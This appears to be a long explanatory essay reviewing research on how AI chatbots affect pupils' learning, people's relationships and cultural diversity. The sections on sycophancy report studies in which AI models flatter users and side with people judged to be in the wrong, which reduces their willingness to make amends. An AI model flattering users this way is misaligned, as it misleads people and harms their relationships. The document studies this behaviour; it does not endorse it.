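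The Tennessee programme costs about $15 a pupil each year. Human tutoring raises achievement by around 0.3 standard deviations on average, but intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars. A poor district might therefore sensibly choose Khan Academy, even though it would mostly be buying structured practice.

### A surprise test after 45 days

These trials measured learning during a course or at the end of it, so they can't show how much pupils remember later, which matters more if the concern is effects that build up over years. Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch* (2025) reports one of the few experiments that tested students later. According to the essay *What do we actually know about the impacts of AI*, 120 students learned some material either with ChatGPT or in the traditional way, then took a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had used ChatGPT scored 57.5%, compared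 with 68.5% for the others.

The ChatGPT group had spent less time studying, but adjusting for study time did not remove the gap. The adjustment may understate ChatGPT's harm, because if ChatGPT leads people to stop studying sooner, any resulting loss is part of its effect.

At Middlebury, students who had been allowed to use AI were still ahead a week later. Study time may be one reason this result differs from Barcaui's. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone a maximum of 35 minutes, and both groups studied for about the same time on average, though AI led students to read more and write less. The longer delay before Barcaui's test could also matter, since students may remember an explanation for a week but not for six. The surprise test had the advantage that people couldn't revise for it, but pupils normally revise for exams, which might narrow the gap. One experiment with 120 people isn't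 enough to tell which of these explanations matter, but researchers could easily repeat it with schoolchildren.

### Estonia's AI Leap

While researchers were running these trials, Estonia introduced AI across its secondary schools through AI Leap, a programme that began in 2025. It trained teachers, taught pupils about AI, and gave those in grades 11 and 12 a version of ChatGPT called ITI, which OpenAI developed with Estonian education experts to support reasoning instead of just giving answers. Brookings' *3 reasons why 'going slow to go fast' is the right approach* (2026) describes the first year's results. The article argues for slowing the use of AI in schools, including through moratoriums, so it may well emphasise the disappointing results.

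Teachers in the programme reported saving an average of 1.8 hours a week on administrative tasks, and 44% said ITI had helped them move from delivering knowledge towards developing critical thinking. But 73.4% agreed that students could produce high-quality work without being able to explain the reasoning behind it.

That last figure is worrying but hard to interpret, because Brookings gives no matching figure for the year before the programme or for schools outside it. Teachers might have said much the same in 2019 about essays that pupils had copied from the internet or written with a parent's help. The programme might have done a great deal of damage if only 30% of teachers had agreed beforehand, but it would have changed little if 70% had. Pupils could also use the ordinary ChatGPT at home, and other chatbots were spreading in the same months, so some of the work they couldn't explain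 may have had nothing to do with ITI.

The survey is better evidence of what pupils thought of ITI than of whether they learned from it, since the Turkish trial showed that students can be wrong about which chatbot is teaching them something. Pupils didn't much like ITI, giving it a net promoter score of −27.5. Companies use this score to measure how likely people are to recommend a product. It is the percentage who are keen minus the percentage who are unenthusiastic, so unenthusiastic pupils outnumbered keen ones by 27.5 percentage points.

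Surveys can also reveal effects that nobody thought to test and that a maths exam would miss. Many Estonian pupils said they now took questions to AI before a teacher. They valued a source of help that didn't judge them, but worried about losing practice in communicating and solving problems together. To find out how much of this the programme caused, Estonia could have started it a year later in half its schools and asked pupils in both groups the same questions, much as Li and colleagues did with university classes.

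### The Brookings premortem

In January 2026, the Brookings report *A New Direction for Students in an AI World* concluded that the risks of using generative AI in children's education currently outweigh the benefits. Its researchers held interviews and focus groups with pupils, parents, teachers and technology experts in 50 countries, and reviewed hundreds of research articles. They called the result a "premortem" because they wanted to identify what could go wrong without waiting for years of data, according to the broadcaster GBH.

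The main risk identified in the report is that pupils will let AI think for them and so fail to develop their own thinking. Another is that chatbots that readily agree with children will leave them less able to cope with people who don't. The report also found that AI could help pupils learn a second language, make lessons more accessible to children with disabilities, and reach girls in Afghanistan whom the Taliban have shut out of school. It cites an American study in which teachers who used AI saved nearly six hours a week, more than three times the Estonian figure.

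A premortem is a sensible way to list dangers, but it is much less suited to deciding whether they outweigh the benefits, because that requires some idea of how likely and how large each one is. William Penuel, a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, makes a similar criticism in *NEPC Review* (2026). He found the report's breadth useful but faulted it for not systematically weighing evidence by quality or type. One pupil told the researchers that with AI "you don't need to (use) your brain". This vividly describes how the pupil uses AI, but it is weaker evidence than the results of a closed-book exam taken by a thousand pupils, some of whom had been randomly assigned to use AI.

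The criticism matters most for the report's claim that AI has already done "daunting" damage. Interviews can't establish that, and the report came out before any of the 2026 trials described above were published. Those trials give little support to the idea that AI tutors are generally harmful in supervised lessons, but they don't test much of the report's case. Brookings distinguishes "narrow" AI, which uses vetted content as part of good teaching, from the "wide" use of general-purpose chatbots not designed for children. It considers wide use far riskier, and the trials in Sierra Leone and Tennessee tested something much closer to narrow AI. No trial has followed pupils who use ordinary chatbots for their homework over several years.

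Brookings could reply that it wants schools to act without waiting for such a trial. But then its readers need to know what to do in the meantime, and Penuel thinks the report is weak here too, because it proposes 12 actions without making clear who should carry them out. The National Education Policy Center's *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI* (2026), which summarises his review, adds that the report gives decision makers little guidance on choosing between its many recommendations. A head teacher who accepted the whole report would still have to work out whether to block chatbots at school when pupils could use them outside it.

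## What is known about AI's effects on relationships?

Many Estonian pupils said they valued getting help from AI without being judged. People often want the same from a friend, and some now use a chatbot as one. Companion chatbots are those designed or used as friends, partners or confidants. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, distinguishes companions, such as Character.AI, from assistants, such as ChatGPT, in *Talking to machines* (2026). It adds that the boundary is blurring because both now remember their users and talk in a human-like way.

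A third of British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, according to a survey of 2,028 people (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). Only 4% did so every day, and general-purpose chatbots were far more popular for this than products sold as companions.

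There are two rival hypotheses about how chatbot use affects people's relationships. The displacement hypothesis is that people give chatbots time and attention they would otherwise have given to other people. A woman who has already told ChatGPT about her awful day, for example, may not call her sister. If so, people who use chatbots more should see less of others and become lonelier, with the largest effects among the heaviest users. The supplement hypothesis is that people use chatbots when they would not otherwise have talked to anyone, such as when the sister is asleep. In that case, loneliness should fall, time with other people should stay the same or rise, and people with few friends should benefit most.

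Surveys often find that heavy users of companion chatbots are lonelier than other people. This may be because chatbots replace human contact, but the same pattern would appear if chatbots reduced loneliness, because lonely people have the most reason to use them.

### Why a chatbot might replace people

A chatbot is always available, so talking to it takes less effort than arranging to see someone. It also tends to agree with its user. Because it doesn't take offence, the user never has to apologise or wait for it to calm down, so these conversations give no practice at making up after a quarrel.

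Brookings' *Policy guardrails needed as babies around the world begin to interact* applies the last of these worries to young children, who learn to manage their feelings partly by encountering difficult feelings in other people. It acknowledges that nobody knows how AI "perfect partners" will affect human relationships. A child with an endlessly patient chatbot still has siblings and classmates to fall out with, so the worry depends on the chatbot taking up much of the child's time.

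Researchers have most directly tested what happens when AI agrees with users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 AI models with people who had answered the same requests for advice. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than the people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

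Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in one of the quarrels from Reddit and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot flattered some of them about as much as commercial products did and didn't flatter the others. The table shows how much the flattery changed people's answers.

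| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smallest in the experiment with real quarrels, which is the most relevant to everyday life. On seven-point scales, flattery raised people's belief that they were in the right by about one point and lowered their willingness to make amends by about half a point. People presumably know more about their own quarrels than about ones they have just read about, so a chatbot is less able to change their minds. Changing the tone from warm to neutral made no detectable difference to either outcome, nor did telling people that the reply came from an AI, so a label saying "you are talking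 to a machine" might do little to reduce the effects of flattery.

In the preprint of the study, Cheng and colleagues (2025) also report that the flattering replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often. This suggests that flattery may work simply because people who hear only about their own side forget that there is another.

The experiments measured what people said they would do straight after one conversation, so nobody knows whether they actually apologized less often. They also compared the flattering chatbot with one that didn't flatter, rather than with a friend, who might well have taken the user's side too. Making amends isn't always right either, especially for someone whose partner mistreats them. But people rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its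 chatbot on users' ratings would therefore tend to make it more flattering without intending to.

### A month with a chatbot

A trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI looked for effects on people's social lives more generally. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, to talk with a businesslike voice or to talk with a more expressive one, and also to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked.

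On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely, as the supplement hypothesis predicts, but they also socialised slightly less, as displacement predicts. Both changes were tiny, with coefficients of −0.02 on scales of 1 to 4 and 0 to 5, respectively. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues point out that other factors, such as the holidays or the time of year, could have caused both changes.

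In a month-long study, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally by the end. The researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable people were at the start, so those initial differences don't fully explain the result. But people chose how long to talk, so other events could have affected both their use and their loneliness. For example, if someone's relationship ended in the second week, the breakup might have made them both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT.

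The randomised comparisons gave less expected results. At average levels of use, people who talked aloud were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent, which doesn't fit the idea that confiding in a chatbot creates dependence. These comparisons are slightly less reliable than the random assignment suggests, because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which was itself affected by the version people received (about 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text).

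The conversations also contained some support for the supplement hypothesis. ChatGPT's typed replies reminded users of the value of human connection about 23% of the time and suggested a social activity about 15% of the time. If users act on these suggestions, the chatbot might displace fewer of their friendships.

Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a chatbot that tries to befriend people affects them differently from one that doesn't. They made five versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B by adding or subtracting different amounts of a "steering vector", a pattern of numbers that strengthens a trait when added to a model's internal calculations and weakens it when subtracted. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences and showed a personal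 interest in the user. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. But people with the warm versions were becoming more attached to them, even as they enjoyed them less. They felt sadder when conversations ended (by 6 points) and were keener to seek AI companionship in future (also by about 6).

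None of this measurably changed participants' well-being. Kirk and colleagues combined measures of loneliness and social connection into a score for social health, and the warm versions changed it by 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10. The effect on emotional health was zero, give or take 0.05. These intervals are narrow, so the trial is fairly strong evidence that using a warm chatbot rather than a cold one for a month has little effect on the average person's well-being.

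The study provides weaker evidence about the effects of using a chatbot at all. For that comparison, the researchers used another 1,506 people who talked to the AI once and answered questions a month later. People who spent a month talking to the AI about personal matters had about the same emotional health as this group, while those who spent the month discussing British politics with it had slightly better emotional health. The researchers had not randomly assigned people to the longer or shorter trial, so I would not read much into the apparent benefit of discussing politics with an AI.

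A smaller trial did include people who had no chatbot. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 participants either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The trial found no overall effect of the companion on loneliness or human relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming. However, with about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is larger than most of the effects on learning in the AI tutor trials.

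These trials tested light use. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the planned conversations totaled at most three hours and twenty minutes. That is too little time to displace many friendships, so the trials barely test the displacement hypothesis.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, including one by De Freitas and colleagues, that suggest companions can relieve loneliness, offer emotional support and help users feel heard. This can be true even if people are just as lonely after a month of use, because the relief they feel after each conversation might not last. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm versions lifted people's mood more than the cold ones did straight after a conversation, but the lift faded over the weeks.

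### Heavy and vulnerable users

An average can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose that a chatbot lowers emotional health by a full standard deviation for one user in fifty and does nothing to anyone else. The average then falls by

1/50 × 1 = 0.02 standard deviations,

which is well within the margin of error of even Kirk and colleagues' large trial. With 100 million users, two million people would be much worse off.

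Kirk and colleagues therefore also looked at individuals, and found that 23% of people came to like the AI less over the month while feeling sadder when conversations ended, a pattern they call a sign of dependency. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version of the AI rather than a cold one. When the conversations were also about personal matters, it was one more for every 11.

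"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. The researchers sorted people by whether two sets of ratings went up or down, and some ratings would move in opposite directions by chance. They also used the more lenient one-sided test. The results are good evidence that warm chatbots make the pattern somewhat more common, but they don't show that a quarter of users have what a doctor would call an addiction.

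People who choose companion chatbots may differ from people whom researchers pay to talk to one. Fang and colleagues found that people who had used companion chatbots before the trial ended it more dependent on ChatGPT. Their earlier use may have made them more dependent, or people who become attached easily may be more likely to seek out companion chatbots.

Zhang and colleagues studied people who had chosen their own companion, and followed them for much longer. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it intensively tended to keep doing so. At the second survey, those who used it more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

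This fits the displacement hypothesis, but the effect on well-being is very small. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person, and their well-being was about 0.02 standard deviations lower as a result. That would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of well-being to the 49th.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues took their measures of chatbot use and time spent with others from the same survey, the second of two. A user whose two closest friends had moved away between surveys would see fewer people and might talk to Character.AI more, and the study would count this as evidence for displacement. After the researchers allowed for people's earlier well-being and current chatbot use, chatbot use a year earlier had no clear direct link to current well-being. 63% of the original users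 didn't answer the second survey, so those whom Character.AI had helped or harmed most could be missing.

Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the number who said they used them for companionship rose from 173 to 217. This might mean people drift from practical uses towards personal ones, but people who wanted company may also have been more likely to keep using chatbots.

### What is known about children

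The large trials of AI companionship tested adults, so most of what researchers know about children comes from surveys and short experiments. *Who's Raising Our Children—Parents or AI?* (Leaver, 2026) describes an eSafety survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, in which 54% had used AI for personal or social reasons. One in five of those had asked it about their mental health. Most of the children who discussed personal problems with AI had first used it for something else, such as homework. A child whose parents allow a chatbot for maths may therefore start confiding in it too.

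Estimates of how many children have used AI companions vary widely. About 10% of the Australian teenagers had used one, while Zhang and colleagues cite a survey that found about three quarters of American teenagers had. The surveys probably used different definitions, since a teenager who once asked a chatbot to play a character may or may not count as a companion user. DIGIT reports figures from the British regulator Ofcom showing that 11% of children aged 8 to 17 had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend".

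Parents may not notice how their children use AI. At a workshop held by the University of Oulu in Finland, some children aged 10 to 12 talked about AI girlfriends and boyfriends. Almost all their parents had thought their child hardly used AI. These are preliminary results from one workshop, but they are a reason to be careful with surveys that ask parents instead of children.

Vulnerable children seem more likely to form a bond with a chatbot. Quartz's *Kids are turning to AI for friendship* describes a report in which half of them say that it feels like talking to a real friend. Leaver adds that disabled and LGBTQIA+ children were more likely than others to use companions. Some of these children may have nobody else to talk to, which would make a chatbot more valuable to them and bad advice from it more serious.

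An experiment at Uppsala University in Sweden, published by Kim Astor and colleagues in September 2026, tested whether young children would choose to ask a parent or ChatGPT. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes it in detail. Thirty-five six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds were given 21 questions each. For each question, the child had to either call a parent in a nearby room or ask ChatGPT, which answered in a lively voice. Seven questions were about facts, such as the distance to the moon, seven were about the child's own life, and seven were about other people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing.

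The researchers scored each child on each type of question, from −7 (always chose the parent) to +7 (always chose ChatGPT). A child with a score of *s* asked ChatGPT (7 + *s*)/2 of the seven questions.

| Type of question | Score at six | Score at eight | Questions put to ChatGPT, out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 2.23 | 2.09 | 4.6 and 4.5 |
| Other people | 2.74 | 2.83 | 4.9 and 4.9 |
| The child's own life | −2.60 | −4.26 | 2.2 and 1.4 |

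The children's preference for ChatGPT on facts is not very surprising. In an earlier study of a voice assistant, *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants*, older children trusted the device more for facts and a person more for personal information. The Uppsala result is more striking because children treated questions about other people's feelings much like questions about the moon. One child said, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." Most of the children (82%) also said that ChatGPT could make mistakes.

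The experiment provides limited evidence about family relationships. The children had just spent about five minutes chatting with ChatGPT, which had their names and interests. Talking to it may have been a novelty, whereas they could talk to their parents any evening. All of them came from one Swedish university city, and the researchers didn't ask why they chose as they did. Children's trust in a chatbot also seems to depend on the alternative. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, Murugavel and Girouard asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 about health questions, and the children chose a doctor over a chatbot in 98% of their answers.

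Nobody knows how taking such questions to a chatbot for years affects a child. In Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (2026), Shah and Murphy-Reuter are particularly concerned about younger children and AI toys. Small children learn language and how to manage their emotions partly through what developmental scientists call "serve and return", in which a baby babbles or points and an adult responds. Unlike an ordinary teddy bear, an AI toy can answer, remember, praise and comfort. Researchers don't yet know whether children treat this as a relationship, or whether it adds to their exchanges with adults or replaces some of them. Brookings calls for researchers to observe children using these products and follow them over time. Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI Report* (2025) likewise describes the long-term effects of chatbots on children's development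 as unknown.

### Character.AI

Character.AI, the service whose users Zhang and colleagues followed, spread long before anyone had such evidence. It opened to the public in September 2022 and lets people talk to invented characters, including friends, romantic partners and therapists. Fang and colleagues cite a figure of 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume. Zhang and colleagues began their survey two years after the launch and published the results four years after it.

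The lawsuits came sooner. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, of Florida, sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had died by suicide that February. She alleged that he had become attached to one of its chatbots and that the product had contributed to his death. Other families brought similar cases. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle hers and several others, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused his death, whereas the coroner in Molly Russell's case heard the evidence and reached a conclusion.

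Axios' *AI companions* (2026) reports that the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide told Congress they believed his death was avoidable. They may be right, but their testimony can't establish it. When millions of teenagers use a product, some of them will die by suicide even if it harms nobody, so investigators need to know what the chatbot said to each teenager who died and what else was happening in their lives.

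Findings about the companies' precautions are firmer. eSafety asked Character.AI and three other companion services how they protected users. Most of the four did not direct people who talked about suicide or self-harm to suitable support. This doesn't show that anyone died as a result, but a regulator can conclude without a year-long study that a chatbot should give a suicidal child a helpline number.

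Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, after the lawsuits and while Zhang and colleagues were still collecting data. The company, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). Companies fail for many reasons, so the bankruptcy is not a finding of harm, and neither is a settlement.

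A buyer won the platform at auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million, which still needs court approval. Character.AI says the service will keep running and users' data will transfer to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. Excluding minors' data protects their privacy but may put one of the largest records of how they used a companion chatbot out of researchers' reach.

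## How could small effects add up across years and a whole culture?

The month-long trials of companion chatbots found little change in the average person's well-being. That result is compatible with the argument that AI is being deployed faster than society understands its effects, because the argument assumes that some effects build up and appear late, when people already depend on the products and can't easily give them up.

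Šucha (2026), in *The silent accumulation*, states the third premise most fully. He compares AI products that regulators treat as low-risk, such as predictive text and recommendation feeds, to the small amounts of lead that authorities once considered safe. He distinguishes three ways exposure could add up. If effects are additive, the total is the sum of each product's effect. If they are synergistic, the products make one another's effects worse. If there is a threshold, nothing noticeable happens until use passes a certain level, and then people change quickly. These versions need different tests, because a trial in which heavier use made no difference would count against an additive effect but not against a threshold that nobody in the trial had reached.

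Šucha offers a theory, with no new data, and much of the research he cites is about smartphones and satellite navigation. He does list findings that would weaken the theory, such as evidence that changes in attention are fully reversible. He also concedes that people use technology consciously, which makes it unlike a pollutant such as lead. A child can choose to write her own essay, for example.

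### Less practice, less skill

Someone who stops doing a task gets worse at it, which gives them more reason to hand it to AI next time. Šucha considers this the best supported of his mechanisms. In *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes a study of software developers learning a new programming language. Those who had AI write or fix their code understood the language less well, while those who asked it for explanations understood it better. Liu and Christian's fractions experiments also support the claim that less practice leads to less skill.

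Whether the loss levels off depends on the step from less skill to more reliance, which researchers have hardly tested. An invented example shows why it matters. Suppose that a woman's skill at writing reports starts at 100, that she forgets a tenth of it each month, and that a month of writing every report herself restores 10 points. If she writes a share *u* of her reports, her skill next month is

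0.9 × skill + 10 × *u*.

If she hands half of them to a chatbot and sticks to that, her skill falls to 64 after a year and eventually settles at 50. She might instead hand over more as she gets worse, so that *u*, the share she does herself, is always her current skill divided by 200. She still starts by handing over half, but her skill now shrinks by 5% every month, to 54 after one year and 29 after two, and keeps falling toward zero.

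After three months her skill would be about 86 in both cases, so a study of that length, like the one of doctors looking for bowel growths, can't show whether a loss will level off. In practice, something usually interrupts the spiral. She might have to write a report in a meeting, or notice that she is struggling and start practising again.

### Children who never learn the skill

A child who relies on AI may have no earlier skill to recover. Klein and Klein, in *The extended hollowed mind*, use "hollowed mind" to mean a state of dependence in which easy answers let people keep skipping the mental effort that learning requires. For example, a boy who has always had a chatbot organize his points might reach 16 without ever having planned an essay.

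This is also a theory, and the direct evidence for it is limited. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, describes a brain-scan study of 31 people using ChatGPT, in which children aged six and seven engaged the networks for attention and self-control less than adults did. The newsletter suggests that AI affects children's brains more than adults'. But six-year-olds differ from adults in self-control with or without a chatbot, and a single scan can't show how a child develops.

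If there is an effect, it could take decades to show up in the adult population. Suppose that chatbots leave everyone who was ten or younger in 2023 worse at some skill by 0.2 standard deviations, and affect nobody older. By 2041 these people would fill 11 of the 47 year groups between the ages of 18 and 64. If the year groups were equal in size, the average for working-age adults would have fallen by only

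11/47 × 0.2 ≈ 0.05 standard deviations.

CFG warns that governments which wait "for the average to move" will always act too late. The arithmetic supports this warning for national averages, but researchers could see a change much sooner by comparing fifteen-year-olds in successive years. Šucha suggests adding such measures to PISA, the international tests that fifteen-year-olds already take. CFG also argues more broadly, and less convincingly, that research on social media was bound to find small average effects whether or not some users came to serious harm. If so, the small averages aren't evidence of hidden harm either.

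Schools could stop the effect from growing by making pupils practise without AI. But most of the adults already affected would stay in the workforce until the 2080s, and they would lack the skill unless they learned it later.

### When everyone assumes that everyone uses it

Expectations can change without anyone losing a skill. Suppose AI adds five marks to an essay and a teacher judges each pupil against the class average. If one pupil in ten uses it, the average rises by half a mark. If 82.5% do, as at Middlebury, it rises by about four. A pupil who writes alone falls further below the average each time a classmate starts using AI, although her essays are as good as before. So she might start using it too, even if she would prefer that nobody did.

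This pressure stops growing once everyone uses AI, and a teacher can remove most of it by having pupils write in class. It is harder to remove if teachers respond by setting longer, more difficult assignments that pupils can't finish without a chatbot, because a teacher who went back to the old assignments would seem to be lowering standards.

### More creative people, more similar ideas

People who consult the same few models may also become more alike. In an early experiment on this, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote very short stories alone, with one idea from an AI model, or with up to five. Lee (2026), in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까*, a Korean article on this research, gives the figures. Readers rated the stories of people offered five ideas 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful than stories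 written alone. But the stories written with AI were more similar to one another, which no writer could have seen by reading only her own story. The increase was about a tenth of the range of similarity among the unaided stories.

Later studies mostly agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, found that AI raised people's individual creativity by 0.27 standard deviations and reduced the diversity of their ideas by 0.86, though the second figure came from only six comparisons in four studies. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 results from 19 studies. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a small effect of 0.33. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random piece of work made with AI would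 then resemble the rest of its group more closely than a random unaided piece resembles its own about 59% of the time. The figure would be 50% with no effect and 73% with Holzner and colleagues' estimate.

*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small effect in essays and artworks from outside the laboratory. They told Dolan that their results don't show a loss of creativity, since each person's work can improve while everyone's becomes more alike.

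Preliminary evidence suggests that people's ideas remain unusually alike after they stop using AI. In one experiment, reported in *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 students worked on creative tasks over a week, some of them with ChatGPT. When the ChatGPT users worked without it on the seventh day and again after 30 days, their extra creativity had disappeared, but their ideas were still unusually alike. The experiment was small, so the result needs repeating.

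Much of the similarity seems to come from the models themselves. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared students' ideas for new products with ideas AI produced by itself. Each set was scored for diversity, with higher scores for more varied ideas. The students' ideas scored 0.773, those from the original GPT-4 0.585, and those from GPT-4 Turbo, released a year later, 0.756. Newer models didn't always score higher. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, scored 0.495 because it kept proposing desk organisers. A mixture of ideas from four companies' models scored 0.763, which was statistically indistinguishable from the students' score.

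This suggests the effect could shrink if people used a variety of models. But Dolan describes a study by Wenger and Kenett in which 22 chatbots gave more similar answers on short creativity tests than 102 people did. Using models from different companies may help with product ideas but do little for other tasks.

The effect also depends on when and how people use AI. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* describes an experiment in which people wrote captions for cartoons. AI made the captions more alike when it helped people think of them, but not when it only helped them choose between their own captions. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), an AI that asked people questions instead of making suggestions left their ideas more diverse than before. Companies could therefore reduce the problem by designing chatbots to ask questions, and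 teachers could reduce it by asking pupils for a plan before they open a chatbot.

### From chatbots into speech

Chatbots have also changed which words people use. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts added to PubMed, a database of biomedical research, in 2024. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied more than 880,000 texts and found that AI polishing kept the main content but reduced the variation in complexity between texts by 21% to 50%. The polished texts also revealed less about their authors' personal traits, which could matter to a doctor who looks for signs of illness in how a patient writes. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) reports that variation in published writing dropped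 sharply when ChatGPT came out.

A writer can paste in a chatbot's words without adopting them, so speech is a better test of whether people have adopted them. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed about 737,000 hours of unscripted podcasts. For each word that ChatGPT favoured, they built a comparison from other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. The table shows how far the use of "delve" diverged from its comparison after the release.

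| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| General sample | +9% | −35% |

The best-known shift in vocabulary, the rise of "delve", reversed within about two years. The word fell below its old level, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed up. The fall began around the time OpenAI released GPT-4o free of charge and more people learned that "delve" was a mark of AI writing. Yakura and colleagues can't tell which mattered more.

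How much of the rise ChatGPT caused is less certain. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise in AI-associated words in unscripted speech, but no significant rise in "delve". It suggests that chatbots may amplify words that were already becoming popular. Yakura and colleagues' comparison words help to rule out this explanation, and when they tested 28 earlier dates as if ChatGPT had come out then, they found no similar acceleration. They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that might say "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, people describing new pictures used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. So people do pick up words from chatbots, though three minutes is a short test of whether they keep them.

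These findings complicate the third premise. The change in speech was cumulative in that nobody could have seen it in a single conversation. But it wasn't late, because researchers could detect it across a large population within 18 months.

### Does it matter if people become more alike?

Saying "meticulous" more often does no harm, and similarity can be useful. If a thousand people ask a chatbot about chest pain, they should all get much the same advice. The danger is that people who rely on the same source make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of five committee members has a one-in-ten chance of overlooking a flaw in a plan. If they judge independently, the chance that all five miss it is

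0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000.

If all five adopt the verdict of one chatbot that is as reliable as they are, the chance is one in ten. A better chatbot would narrow the gap, but it would have to be much more reliable than they are to close it.

Similarity might also build on itself. USC Dornsife quotes Morteza Dehghani, one of Sourati's co-authors, as saying that AI's output becomes part of shared knowledge and then trains the next generation of AI. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems, without any retraining, repeatedly described and redrew their own pictures until they arrived at bland stock images. But people seldom leave AI to work only from its own output, and they restore some variety when they edit or reject results.

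AI can add variety too. The investment firm Baillie Gifford (2026) gives the example of the board game Go, in which the program AlphaGo found strategies that centuries of human play had missed. Professional players studied them and made better decisions. Go players find out whether a strange move wins, but a pupil with a strange idea for an essay may just get a lower mark.

CFG worries that personalised answers will leave people without shared facts, which is almost the opposite of people becoming more alike. Both could happen, since people might come to write alike while believing different things. Chatbots that remember their users might also make people's ideas less similar than experiments with a single standard model suggest.

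### How hard would it be to turn back?

The fourth premise depends on what people have arranged around a chatbot, as the Collingridge dilemma would predict. A school might sign a three-year contract for one, redesign its writing course around it, and not replace the teacher who ran the old course when she retires. In the first month, the school could reverse its decision by cancelling the licence. By the fifth year, it would have to redesign the course again, find someone who could teach it, and persuade pupils to give up the habit of using the chatbot.

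Some of these obstacles last longer than others. The contract expires by itself, and a few teachers could rewrite the course over a summer. Lost expertise takes longest to replace. A law firm that hires no trainees for five years can still recruit experienced lawyers from its rivals. But if every firm does this, they will all have the same shortage, and spending more money won't give new trainees five years' experience any sooner.

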